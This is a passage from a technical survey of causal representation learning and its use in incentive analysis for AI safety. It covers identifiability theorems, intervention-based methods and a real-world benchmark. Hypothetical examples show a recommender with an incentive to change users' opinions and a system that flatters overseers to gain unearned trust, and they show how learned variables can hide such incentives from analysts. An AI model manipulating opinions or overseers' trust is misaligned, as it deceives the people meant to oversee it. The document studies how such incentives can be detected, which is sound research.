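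Causal links among the latent variables make them even harder to identify. Each variable is a function of its causes and its own noise, so together the variables are a function of the noises alone. A learner can therefore treat the independent noises as the latent variables, absorb the whole causal model into the mixing function, and draw a graph with no arrows. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the "spurious ICA solution". In the crude recommender, where the user's opinion was $O = R + \varepsilon$, the noise is $O' = O - R$. Replacing $O$ with $O'$ is the re-description that hid the system's incentive to change opinions. A single dataset cannot rule it out without further assumptions.

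### One perfect intervention per variable

Experiments can exclude it. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) study latent variables that depend linearly on one another and are observed through a linear mixing function, which is the same in every dataset. The learner has one dataset collected without intervention and several others, each from an intervention on a single latent variable, but does not know in advance which variable each intervention targets. Their example is exposing cells to different small molecules, each of which disrupts only one cellular mechanism.

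They prove that one perfect intervention on each latent variable is enough to determine the variables, their graph and the targets of the interventions, up to order and scale. They also prove that, in the worst case, fewer single-variable interventions are not enough. Their two-variable example shows why. It can describe a recommender whose users react against what they see. Let $R$ be the slant of the posts and $O$ the slant of the user's later opinions, with

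$$O = -R + \varepsilon,$$

where $R$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent standard Gaussians. The site logs two quantities, $X_1 = 2R - 2O$ and $X_2 = 2O - R$.

A rival model replaces $O$ with $O' = O + R$, which equals $\varepsilon$ and so is independent of $R$. In this model, $X_1 = 4R - 2O'$ and $X_2 = 2O' - 3R$. Both models give $X_1$ and $X_2$ variances of 20 and 13 and a covariance of $-16$. An intervention that reduces the variance of $R$ from 1 to ¼ does not distinguish the models either, because both then predict variances of 8 and 6.25 and a covariance of $-7$.

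We can add data from a perfect intervention on $O$, which replaces the user's opinion with fresh standard Gaussian noise. The variances become 8 and 5, and the covariance becomes $-6$. In this dataset $O'$ is correlated with $R$, although the rival model has no arrow between them. Because a perfect intervention only removes arrows, it could not have created this correlation, so the rival model cannot explain the data.

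The three datasets also lead directly to the right variables. For Gaussian data centred on zero, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus half of a quadratic expression, whose coefficients come from inverting the matrix of variances and covariances. Write $q_0$ for this expression in the undisturbed data, and $q_R$ and $q_O$ for the same expression under the two interventions:

$$q_0 = \tfrac{13}{4}x_1^2 + 8x_1x_2 + 5x_2^2,$$
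$$q_R = \tfrac{25}{4}x_1^2 + 14x_1x_2 + 8x_2^2,$$
$$q_O = \tfrac{5}{4}x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2.$$

The learner can then proceed as follows.

1. Subtracting gives $q_R - q_0 = 3(x_1 + x_2)^2$. A single squared term means that the target has no latent causes and that the target is $x_1 + x_2$. Indeed, $X_1 + X_2 = R$.
2. For the other intervention, $q_O - q_0 = -(x_1 + x_2)(2x_1 + 3x_2)$. This is not a multiple of a square, so the target has a cause, which can only be $R$.
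3. The variance of $x_1 + x_2$ is still 1 under the intervention on $O$, so $R$ contributes $(x_1+x_2)^2$ to $q_O$. Removing that leaves $(\tfrac12 x_1 + x_2)^2$, and $\tfrac12 X_1 + X_2$ is $O$.
4. Removing the same term from $q_0$ leaves $(\tfrac32 x_1 + 2x_2)^2$, which is $(O + R)^2$. The noise in the undisturbed data is therefore $O + R$, so $O = -R + \varepsilon$.

The general proof works down the graph in much the same way, repeatedly finding a variable with no causes and projecting it out. Step 3 requires the intervention on $O$. Squires and colleagues also consider an intervention on $O$ with none on $R$. The data then determine the direction of the arrow, but preliminary computations suggest that they do not determine its strength or the mixing.

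"Necessary" here means necessary under the assumptions. The proof uses only variances and covariances, because Gaussian data contain no further information. A learner who knows more about the shape of the distributions, or who can intervene on several variables at once, may need fewer experiments.

### Mixing functions of any shape

A camera image is not a linear mixture of the hidden variables behind it, and a user's behaviour presumably isn't either. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth invertible mixing function and place no parametric restrictions on the causal mechanisms. For two hidden variables, they prove that data without interventions, plus data from one perfect intervention on each variable, are enough. For more than two, they require two different perfect interventions on each variable, and the learner must know which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same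 variable.

The subtraction above already contains the main idea of the proof, because subtracting the logarithms of two densities gives the logarithm of their ratio. The density of the observations is the density of the latent variables multiplied by a factor for how the mixing function stretches space. Dividing one dataset's density by another's cancels that factor and every causal mechanism that the intervention didn't change. For an intervention on $R$, this leaves only $\tilde p(R)/p(R)$, the density of $R$ with the intervention divided by its density without it.

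Suppose a rival model has variables $R'$ and $O'$, so that $R = \psi(R', O')$ for some function $\psi$, and treats the intervention as one on $R'$. With $q$ and $\tilde q$ now standing for the densities of $R'$, the two models agree on the data only if

$$\frac{\tilde q(R')}{q(R')} = \frac{\tilde p(\psi(R', O'))}{p(\psi(R', O'))}.$$

The left side does not change with $O'$. If the ratio $\tilde p/p$ has a nonzero slope everywhere, $\psi$ cannot change with $O'$ either, so $R'$ is a rescaled copy of $R$.

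The last step of the argument uses the perfect intervention on $O$, which gives $O$ the same distribution for every value of $R$. The same is true of $O'$ in the rival model. For each value of $R$, the translation from $O'$ to $O$ must therefore map the fixed distribution of $O'$ to that of $O$. In one dimension, only two smooth invertible functions can do this, one increasing and one decreasing, so the translation cannot vary with $R$. Under a soft intervention, the distributions could still depend on $R$, and this step would fail.

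However, the rival model might attribute the intervention on $R$ to $O'$ and the intervention on $O$ to $R'$. Von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude this with a genericity condition, which requires that the mechanisms before and after the interventions are not finely tuned to one another. They argue that mechanisms chosen at random should satisfy it. With $n$ variables, there are $n! - 1$ ways to misassign the interventions. Using paired experiments avoids having to deal with all of them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one intervention per variable would still be enough under suitable conditions.

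Some of the other assumptions are harder to accept for systems that contain agents. The theorem requires faithfulness, which means that causal influences must not cancel out, but a well-designed controller is built to make them cancel. For example, a good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather, so the outdoor and room temperatures look unrelated, even though the weather affects the room through both the walls and the heating. An AI system that holds some quantity steady could mislead a learner in the same way.

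If the assumptions hold, the learner can recover the strength of causal arrows as well as the verdicts on incentives. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measure an arrow's strength by how much the joint distribution changes when one cuts the arrow and gives its target an independent copy of the cause. They prove that relabelling and rescaling the variables don't change this number. Control incentives are either present or absent, so such a measure could help an analyst see which links in a path matter most.

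### Soft interventions

Most real changes to a system are soft. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of RNA interference, which alters how a gene behaves without disconnecting it from its causes. Similarly, a website redesign may change how strongly users react to posts without making their opinions independent of what they read.

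In the two-variable example, suppose the intervention on opinions only weakens the reaction, so that $O = -\tfrac12 R + \varepsilon$. The learner then finds $(O + \tfrac12 R)^2$ instead of $O^2$ at step 3, and still finds $(O + R)^2$ at step 4. It can tell that the second variable is some combination $O + cR$, but not which value of $c$ gives the user's opinion. Squires and colleagues prove that this is typical. In the linear setting, one soft intervention per variable determines which variables are ancestors of which, but not the individual arrows. This requires that an intervention on a variable with causes change more than the amount of noise. Later work on the same setting finds that each learned variable may be a mixture of a true variable and its ancestors.

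The graphical test for a control incentive depends only on whether the decision is an ancestor of a variable and that variable is an ancestor of utility. If the model includes the decision and utility, the ancestor relations are therefore enough to apply the test. Mixing variables with their ancestors also cannot create the false incentive in the coin example, because neither $A$ nor $B$ causes the other and so they cannot be mixed into $P$ and $Q$.

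An analyst may not know what the verdict is about. If $c$ is large, $O + cR$ mostly reflects the slant of the posts, so an analyst might label it "content shown" and dismiss a control incentive on it as harmless. If $c = 1$, the learned quantity is pure noise in the undisturbed data. The graph would still correctly contain an arrow from posts to opinions, but applying the full definition to that quantity with the undisturbed mechanisms would show no control incentive.

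Response incentives depend on the individual arrows in the graph. Suppose rain affects Mr Jones's grass only through soil moisture, and he can observe both the moisture and a rain gauge. Once he knows the moisture, he learns nothing more about the grass from the gauge, so he has no response incentive on its reading. A graph that records only ancestors cannot show that rain affects the grass only through soil moisture. If the analyst draws an arrow for every ancestor relation, the graph will include one from rain to grass. The gauge then appears to carry extra information about the grass, and the test wrongly indicates a response incentive on its reading.

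Ng and colleagues recover all the arrows without requiring perfect interventions or knowledge of the targets, and an environment may change several mechanisms at once. But they restrict the latent variables to certain models, such as those in which each variable is an arbitrary smooth function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. In such a model, if a variable has no effects, some third derivatives of the log-density are exactly zero. The learner can use these zeros to find the last variable in the causal order, identify its causes, remove it and repeat the process. The method's conditions require eight sufficiently different environments even for two linked variables.

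Even then, each learned variable may still be mixed with its "surrounding parents", the causes of the variable that also directly cause every one of its effects. Suppose $R$ is a surrounding parent of $O$, and we replace $O$ with $O + cR$. The formula for each effect of $O$ must then subtract $cR$. Because $R$ is already a direct cause of each effect, the graph needs no new arrow, and the change can't be detected from the data. In the standard recommender diagram, posts and later opinions together determine clicks, so posts are a surrounding parent of opinions. The ambiguity therefore affects opinions, the variable that worries safety researchers. It would disappear if clicks depended on opinions alone.

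In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) reach the same degree of recovery when both the mixing and the causal links are linear. They need only as many environments as latent variables, provided the links vary enough in strength between environments and at most one noise variable is Gaussian. The noise distributions may also differ between environments, as they would if laboratories used different instruments.

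### Fewer experiments, and none

Running one experiment per variable is a lot of work when there are forty variables. CITRIS, the method that Lippe worked on, can use interventions with several targets, but the targets must be known. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) drops that requirement for linear models. In its set-up, each environment holds an unknown group of latent variables constant. For any two variables, some environment must hold the first constant while the second varies, and another must do the opposite.

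The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Eight environments are enough for forty variables, because one can freeze each variable in a different set of four, and none of the 70 such sets contains another. Lee and colleagues note that nobody could improve on logarithmic growth even if all the variables were visible and all the targets known.

The result holds because freezing a variable removes from the data the direction in which it moved the observations. For any given variable, every other variable is frozen in at least one of the environments that leave the given one free. The only direction of variation common to all those environments therefore belongs to the given variable. The learner is not given the targets, meaning which variables each environment freezes, but it can infer them from how the spaces of variation in different environments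 overlap. The theorem also requires data at two noise levels, between which no two variables' noise variances change in the same proportion.

Lee and colleagues also bound the error that remains when data are limited. Most theorems about latent causal variables describe what an infinite sample would determine, and Lee and colleagues know of only one earlier work with comparable bounds. Such bounds are important for a safety argument because a learner with too little data may miss a weak arrow, making an incentive appear absent.

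A learner may need no experiments if the latent variables are discrete. One application in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) is educational testing, where the latent variables are skills that a student has or lacks and the observations are answers to questions. For any two skills, there must be a question that depends on the first but not the second, and vice versa. There must also be at least $2K + 1$ questions for $K$ skills, with at least three that depend on each skill. Students who have all the skills that a question depends on must have a higher expected score on it than students who lack any of them.

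The proof narrows the possible re-descriptions in stages. With two skills, a student can be in one of four states, and there are 24 ways to permute four states. A result about the decomposition of multi-dimensional tables shows that, apart from exceptional parameter values, any rival model must correspond to one of these permutations. The pattern of which questions depend on which skills leaves eight, which differ only in whether the two skills are exchanged and whether "has" and "lacks" are swapped for each skill. The condition on scores rules out swapping "has" and "lacks", which leaves only the original model and the one with the skills exchanged, so the skills cannot even be rescaled.

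The graph is the weak point, because the data determine it only up to Markov equivalence. As Ni explains, two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, and such graphs can disagree about the direction of some arrows. That disagreement can change which incentives a diagram admits. Suppose posts affect both a user's mood and the user's opinions, and only opinions affect clicks. If mood also affects opinions, there is a directed path from posts through mood to clicks, and the diagram admits a control incentive on mood. If opinions affect mood instead, there is no such path. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so the data could not distinguish them. Knowing that posts come before clicks does not help, because the undetermined arrow is between two hidden variables.

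The requirement for sparse measurement is also restrictive. An examiner can write questions that test only one or two skills, but nearly everything in a recommender's logs may depend on the user's mood, opinions and interests together. The theorems of Squires et al. and von Kügelgen et al. hold even when every observation depends on every latent variable.

### The premise of a true set of variables

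These results all assume that a fixed set of latent variables generated the data. In the recommender example, $R$ and $O$ were the right variables because the first equation defined them that way. The theorems establish when a learner can find such variables, assuming that they exist and that the same mixing function applies in every environment.

Even the number of variables is often an assumption. In the linear case, Squires and colleagues can infer the number of latent variables from the number of independent directions in which the data vary, but von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that it is known, as do Chen and colleagues. If two latent variables share a cause outside the model, one can always add that cause as another latent variable. However, as von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge, this can make the system very large, and the observations may then no longer contain enough information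 to recover every variable.

The table assumes that this premise holds and that the designers already know the decision and the utility.

| Data and assumptions | What the data determine | Do incentive verdicts survive? |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset, independent latent variables, unrestricted mixing (Hyvärinen and Pajunen; Locatello and colleagues) | No individual variable | No |
| Linear model, one perfect intervention per variable (Squires and colleagues) | Variables up to order and scale; all arrows | Yes |
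| Any smooth invertible mixing; one perfect intervention per variable for two variables, two per variable for more (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Variables up to order and rescaling; all arrows | Yes, if influences do not cancel |
| Linear model, one soft intervention per variable (Squires and colleagues) | Ancestor relations; variables mixed with their ancestors | Control verdicts from the graph do, but labels may mislead; response verdicts may not |
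| Varied environments, with restrictions on the noise (Ng and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) | All arrows; variables mixed with surrounding parents | Verdicts from the graph do, but labels may mislead |
| Linear model, a logarithmic number of environments that each freeze several variables (Lee and colleagues) | Variables up to order and scale; all arrows | Yes |
| One dataset, discrete latent variables, sparse measurement (Zhang and colleagues) | Variables up to order; arrows up to Markov equivalence | Only if they do not depend on an unresolved arrow |

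## Actions, interventions and whose variables are found

The recovery theorems assume that someone has intervened on the hidden variables and kept the results of each experiment separate. A scientist can do this in a laboratory, but on a social media site the changes come from the posts the recommender picks, engineers' trials of new features, and outside events. Most of these changes were not designed as interventions on hidden variables, so the variables a learner finds depend on what people and machines happened to do.

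### Time sequences with known targets

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) starts from a sequence of images of a system whose hidden variables change over time. Each image comes with a list of the variables that someone has just intervened on, but not their new values. Variables affect one another only from one step to the next, and a variable may have several dimensions, as an object's position does.

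A neural network turns each image into a set of numbers. The method assigns each number either to one of the listed variables or to a leftover group, and trains a model to predict the next step's numbers from the current ones. In this model, the numbers assigned to a variable can respond only to interventions on that variable, and the leftover numbers cannot respond to any intervention.

This restriction makes it possible to tell the variables apart. Suppose a ball moves on a plane, and its horizontal and vertical positions are both Gaussian with constant variances. Without interventions, any two perpendicular axes describe the motion equally well. If someone sometimes moves the ball only sideways, that intervention changes its position along both axes of a diagonal pair, which the model forbids. If every intervention changes both the horizontal and vertical positions, the ambiguity remains.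 Lippe and colleagues prove that if interventions always change two variables together, or never change either, the data cannot separate them under at least one causal graph.

Interventions can also split a variable in two. In another example, the ball sits in one of two boxes, and the only intervention moves it to the same spot in the other box. The method recovers which box the ball is in, and puts its position within the box in the leftover group. If the intervention had also scrambled the position within the box, the method would have recovered the full position. The method finds a "minimal causal variable", the part of a variable that depends on the available intervention.

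The method did well on simulated data. For rendered images with seven hidden variables, including an object's shape, position and rotation, the numbers it learned predicted the true variables with an average $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The best comparison method scored 0.80.

### Binary interactions with unknown targets

Listing the targets of every intervention is hard when nobody has named the variables. A successor method, *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023), drops this requirement. It gives the learner a description of each action, such as the position of a robot arm, but not a list of the variables the action affects. Instead, it assumes that every variable behaves in exactly two ways, one when the agent interacts with it and one when the agent doesn't. The action and the previous state together determine which one applies.

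To see why this helps, let $A$ and $B$ be hidden variables with independent Gaussian noise of the same size. Interacting with either one raises its average from 0 to 1. The noise alone cannot distinguish $A$ and $B$ from their sum and difference, but the averages can:

| The agent interacts with | $A$ | $B$ | $A+B$ | $A-B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
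| $B$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

$A$ and $B$ each have two possible averages, while their sum and difference each have three. An on–off switch cannot produce three averages, so the learner can reject these mixtures without being told what any action did.

Each variable needs only a distinct pattern of interactions, meaning that no variable's switch is a function of another's, so the agent never has to change one variable at a time. If the switches do not depend on the previous state, $\lfloor \log_2 K \rfloor + 2$ different actions can be enough for $K$ variables, or seven actions for forty variables. Seven actions allow 128 on–off patterns, or 63 after removing "always on" and "always off" and counting each pattern and its opposite as one. The theorem also has a condition that rules out interactions affecting every variable in the same regular way. With noise like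 that in the example, the effect of an interaction must vary with the previous state, and differently for each variable. Objects that a robot arm knocks into usually meet this condition, because each one's path depends on its own speed and position.

Lippe and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In the simplest, a robot arm touched coloured tiles, and the method recovered the hidden variables (six or nine of them) and the interactions, even with the minimum number of actions. The results for the other two environments follow. "Match" is the average $R^2$ between each true variable and its learned counterpart, and "leakage" is how well the best of the other learned variables predicts that true variable, ideally 0.

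| Environment | BISCUIT: match / leakage | Best match among three earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Three-fingered robot handling a cube | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Kitchen with 18 variables | 0.96 / 0.15 | 0.63 |

The learned switches are themselves useful for incentive analysis because they show which variables an action affects directly. Each of these variables gets an arrow from the decision, and every path relevant to the control-incentive test starts with one of those arrows.

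### What the available actions leave out

When these methods failed to separate variables, the agent's actions had not separated them either. The robot's fingers always affected the cube's position, rotation and velocity together, so Lippe and colleagues scored the three as a single variable. In the kitchen, the method mixed up the egg and the plate. The researchers think this is because the two objects cannot overlap and the agent can pick up only one at a time.

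A later method, from *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025), makes the dependence on actions explicit by comparing what happens after each action with what happens if the agent does nothing. Dividing one probability density by the other cancels everything the action did not change, much as in the proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues. The paper's example is a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Comparing the result of flipping each switch with the result of leaving both alone separates power from colour, but does not isolate the lamp's weight, which neither switch changes.

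One test environment was a grid world in which an agent picks up a key and opens a door. The door does not move during an episode. The method did not recover the door's vertical position, although the agent needs to know where the door is to open it.

This matters even for control incentives, which an agent has only on variables it can influence, because influence can be indirect. Lippe and colleagues argue that the variables an agent can influence directly and independently have the most practical relevance. Their version of the video game Pong had interventions on the ball and the paddles but none on the score, and the method correctly put the score in the leftover group. But a player who wants points has a control incentive on the score, because moving the paddle changes the score by way of the ball. With only one such variable, the leftover group is easy to interpret. If a user's mood,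 opinions and habits all ended up there, an analyst would have them together in one unlabelled block.

Response incentives are affected more directly. An agent that must reach the door has a response incentive on the door's position even though it can't move the door. In the university example, there is also a response incentive on an applicant's race, which no admissions decision can change.

### Actions as changes of state

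The methods so far assume that an action corresponds to an intervention on some set of variables. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, asks what would justify this assumption. He treats an action as a function from world states to world states, such as the change a robot makes by running a certain policy. After the agent acts, a process runs and produces an outcome. In his example, a robot arm can move dominoes, put up barriers and choose which domino to push, and the process is the push and everything that falls as a result.

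A mechanism, in this account, is a rule that predicts one part of the outcome from other parts and still works after many further actions. For example, one can predict whether a domino falls from whether its neighbour falls. This rule still works if the robot removes dominoes further up the line, but not if the robot puts a barrier between the two. An action is a "surgical" intervention on a variable if it invalidates exactly one mechanism and replaces it with a new one that also still works after many further actions.

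Cohen also gives a condition for a simplified model to be accurate. Let $x(s)$ be the model's summary of a full state $s$. Write $\bar a$ for what an action does to the full state and $a$ for what the model takes it to do to the summary. The model must satisfy

$$x(\bar a(s)) = a(x(s))$$

for every state and action, so that acting and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then acting. A matching condition covers the process that follows. Raising LDL and raising HDL are different functions on the full state, so total cholesterol is no longer ambiguous as a target of intervention. Cohen concedes that defining interventions in such detail is impractical in most sciences.

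His framework suggests a test for learned variables. When he translates an ordinary structural causal model into it, interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable overwrites an earlier one. If flattering a person before giving them bad news has a different effect from flattering them afterwards, flattery and bad news are not surgical interventions on separate variables.

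The framework does not specify which variables to use. Cohen assumes that someone has divided the outcome into variables, and compares them to coordinates in physics, which we should usually not regard as intrinsic to the system. He also does not expect one graph to cover every action, since pushing the dominoes from the other end reverses the arrows. A causal influence diagram, by contrast, has a single fixed graph.

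He also leaves open which actions to include among those nobody can perform, such as removing the moon to see what would happen to the tides. The definition of a control incentive relies on such an action, because it depends on what would happen if a user's opinion took the value it would have had under different posts while the actual posts kept all their other effects. A recommender cannot do this, so its logs can never contain a direct test of what would happen.

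### When an action counts as an intervention

Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish actions, which people and machines perform in the world, from interventions, which are operations in a model. A causal model makes testable predictions only once someone specifies which actions correspond to which interventions.

In the dialogue between Sofia and Omar, $A$ and $B$ are jointly normal with mean 0, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 1. Two models fit these data:

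- If $A$ causes $B$, then $B$ is $A$ plus noise with variance 1. Setting $B$ to 5 leaves $A$ with mean 0 and variance 1.
- If $B$ causes $A$, then $A$ is $B/2$ plus noise with variance ½. Setting $B$ to 5 gives $A$ a mean of 2.5 and a variance of ½.

No experiment can settle whether $A$ causes $B$ or $B$ causes $A$ if each side may reject any attempt that contradicts its belief. Sofia, who believes that $A$ causes $B$, rejects any attempt to set $B$ that changes $A$, such as one that sets $B$ to 5 and makes $A$ always equal to 1. A rival who believes that $B$ causes $A$ could just as well reject the attempt she accepts and wait for one that gives $A$ a mean of 2.5.

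The four reasonable-looking conditions that force this circularity are:

- **D1.** If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
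- **D4.** If an action creates dependencies that the graph does not allow, it does not count as an intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as some intervention $d$. By D4, the action's results fit the graph, so some intervention $e$ in the model predicts them exactly, though $e$ may have to alter every mechanism. If we add $e$ to the interventions under consideration, the action counts as $e$ by D1 and still counts as $d$ by D3. D2 then requires $d$ and $e$ to have the same predicted results. So the action can count as $d$ only if the prediction for $d$ is correct.

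Avoiding the circle means giving up a condition, and each choice has a drawback. Allowing only perfect interventions violates D1. Omar's first, clumsy attempt gives $A$ a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and leaves $B$ correlated with $A$ but with a mean of 0. Under this rule, the attempt counts as an intervention on $A$ alone, and Sofia's model predicts that such an intervention will give $B$ a mean of 2. The attempt therefore refutes her model, even if $A$ does cause $B$.

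Another rule violates D2 by counting any action that sets $B$ to 5 as an intervention on $B$, whatever else the action changes. The result with $A$ always equal to 1 then refutes Sofia's model. So an action that affects several variables at once can refute a model that would be correct for more targeted actions.

A compromise is to count only the simplest way of making a change as an intervention. If people in a study of smoking also start exercising to protect their hearts, their behaviour seems too elaborate to count as an intervention on smoking alone. But the answer then depends on how simplicity is measured. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a person who can go to one of three places on the left, two of which give a reward of +1 and one −1. A model predicts that going left gives +1 two-thirds of the time. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose among the three places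 at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, because the nearest place gives −1.

These results limit what one can conclude from a recovery theorem. Even if a learner recovers the latent variables up to order and rescaling, its causal model may wrongly predict the effects of actions that were not in the data. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing correct predictions requires assumptions about all possible actions, including those nobody has tried. If every action changes only one latent variable, reordering or rescaling the variables is harmless, and no version of them is more correct than another.

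One proposal defines a causal representation by whether its predictions come true, given a set of interventions and a non-circular rule for matching actions to those interventions. Under this definition, there is no unique causal representation. The definition is too weak on its own because a single variable that is always 0 satisfies it. Researchers must therefore also say what they want the variables for. For incentive analysis, the variables must include the things people worry about an AI system controlling.

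### Reports, flattery and trust

An overseer's trust in an AI system is hard to change without changing something else too. Evidence that a piece of work went well tends to raise both the overseer's opinion of the work and their trust in the system that did it. Nobody knows how to perform a perfect intervention on trust, which would fix its level regardless of what the overseer learned.

A small example shows how this affects conclusions about incentives. Suppose a system can either stay silent or give the overseer a favourable report. Let $T$ be the overseer's trust and $S$ their belief that the work succeeded. Both have independent Gaussian noise with the same variance, and a report raises the mean of each by 1. The system's utility is $U = T$, so it has a control incentive on $T$ but not on $S$.

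If the data contain only silence and reports, $T$ and $S$ always change together. The variables $V = T + S$ and $W = T - S$ then fit the data as well as $T$ and $S$ do, with $U = (V + W)/2$. A report raises $V$ by 2 and does not affect $W$, so the system has a control incentive on $V$ and none on $W$. Because $W$ is the overseer's trust beyond what the apparent success of the work supports, an analyst might reasonably label it "unearned trust" and conclude that the system has no incentive to create any.

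For a system that can only report or stay silent, this is correct. Now suppose it discovers flattery, which raises trust without changing what the overseer believes about the work:

| Action | $T$ | $S$ | $V$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Flatter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The system can now change $W$, and $W$ affects its utility, so the verdict changes from absent to present. The new data would also let the learner correct its variables, because $V$ now has three averages while $T$ and $S$ each have two. But the learner gets these data only after the system has started flattering people, and incentive analysis is meant to anticipate such behaviour.

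### How much varied data can help

The best reply is that designers can create the variation themselves instead of waiting for the system to supply it. They could tell some overseers about the system's record on other tasks, which should mainly affect trust. An independent auditor could tell other overseers whether the present task succeeded, which should mainly affect belief about the work. Neither action is surgical, but BISCUIT's theorem requires only that the patterns of interaction differ. Ng and colleagues' results for general environments do not even require binary interactions. Some methods also use structure other than the effects of actions. In the grid world with the door, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues found that an earlier method, which looks for sparse dependencies among the variables, partly recovered the door's position.

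So trust may still be learnable even though it is hard to change on its own. But the method of Ng and colleagues would need many different environments to learn it, and the result may still be ambiguous. Overseers who express trust in different ways would also violate the assumption that the mixing function is the same in every environment.

Their theorem also leaves a variable mixed with its surrounding parents, which are those of its causes that also directly affect everything it affects. Suppose, more realistically than in the example, that an overseer's trust depends partly on whether the work seems to have succeeded, and that both trust and apparent success influence approval. Apparent success is then a surrounding parent of trust, so the learner can recover trust only as $T + cS$ for some unknown $c$. If $c = -1$, this is again $W$, unearned trust. The graph still correctly shows whether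 a path exists, but the analyst cannot tell from the data whether the variable on that path is trust or unearned trust.

Varied data also cover only the actions someone thought to include. A more capable system will probably have ways of influencing people that its designers never tried, and Jørgensen and colleagues' point about untested actions applies to all of them. Designers could at least watch for signs that the learned variables no longer fit. In the example, a third average for $V$ would be such a sign, detectable above the noise once the system had flattered overseers often enough.

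## Tests of whether variables are recovered

Researchers usually test methods for learning causal variables on data simulated to fit the methods' assumptions. Such tests show that the code works as the theory predicts, but data from real cameras and sensors seldom fit those assumptions exactly. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tried three methods on a laboratory device whose true causal variables they knew, and none consistently recovered those variables.

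### The light tunnel

At one end of the device, red, green and blue LEDs shine through two rotating polarising filters towards a camera. Sensors measure the light at several points, the current the LEDs draw, and the filter angles. A computer sets the brightness of each colour and the angle of each filter, and these five settings are the hidden variables.

The researchers could make the settings depend on one another however they liked, so they gave each method hidden variables and interventions that met its assumptions. They could not adjust the mixing function, the physical process that turns settings into pictures, but it is fairly simple. A neural network trained on images labelled with the correct settings can determine all five settings from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

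The first method, Contrastive CRL, needs an intervention on each hidden variable. It assumes linear causal links with Gaussian noise, and a mixing function that may be curved but adds no noise of its own. Gamella and colleagues gave it 60,000 images, 10,000 from the undisturbed system and 10,000 from an intervention on each setting. They scored the result by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true variable $Z_i$ with a different learned variable $\hat Z_{\pi(i)}$, choosing the pairing that gives the highest average correlation:

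$$\text{MCC} = \max_\pi \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\text{corr}(Z_i, \hat Z_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

On the real images the method scored 0.285, where 1 is perfect, and five runs from different random starting points produced very different graphs. The researchers then replaced the tunnel with a simulator that computes noiseless images from the same settings, and the score rose to 0.891. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing. In the real tunnel the LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors, and the filters change how much the flicker and the errors matter.

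CITRIS had scored an average $R^2$ of 0.98 on its developers' rendered images. It did badly on both the real tunnel and the noiseless simulator, so noise does not explain its poor results.

| Method and measure | Real tunnel | Noiseless simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL: MCC (ideally 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL: errors in the graph (ideally 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: match, $R^2$ (ideally 1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
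| CITRIS: leakage, $R^2$ (ideally 0) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

These results are not fully comparable with the earlier CITRIS results. The CITRIS developers used an extra measure, which requires the true variables, to help choose among trained models. Gamella and colleagues left this measure out because anyone who needed the method would lack those variables.

The third method compares different kinds of observation to find what they have in common. The camera image depends on all five settings, while one group of sensors depends only on the colours, so comparing the two should isolate the colours. It did, even though different colours can produce similar readings in those sensors, which breaks one of the method's assumptions. When the image was compared with an angle sensor, the part of the method that processes images failed to recover the angle, both in the simulator and in the tunnel. This comparison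 should have been easier, because the sensor's reading is almost a copy of the angle.

A method can fail because its assumptions are false or because training does not find the solution that exists in theory. For Contrastive CRL, results from the simulator suggest that an assumption about the mixing is false. Gamella and colleagues could not determine why the other two methods failed, despite searching over training settings, reproducing the original experiments and consulting the developers of two of the methods. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, they corrected some details in the paper, mainly to make clear that different settings always give different images, but their conclusion about all three methods did not change.

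### How good a score would have to be

Incentive analysis can go wrong even with a score around 0.891. In the crude recommender, the user's opinion was $O = R + \varepsilon$, and replacing it with $O' = O - R$ hid the system's incentive to change opinions. Suppose the posts $R$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent and have equal variance. A method that learned $R$ and $O'$ would match $R$ perfectly, and the correlation between $O$ and $O'$ would be $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. Its MCC would be 0.85, even though its variables would hide the incentive to change opinions.

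Contrastive CRL made two errors in the graph in each of its five runs on the simulator. These errors matter too, because five variables form only ten pairs that an arrow could join, and a single missing arrow can hide an incentive.

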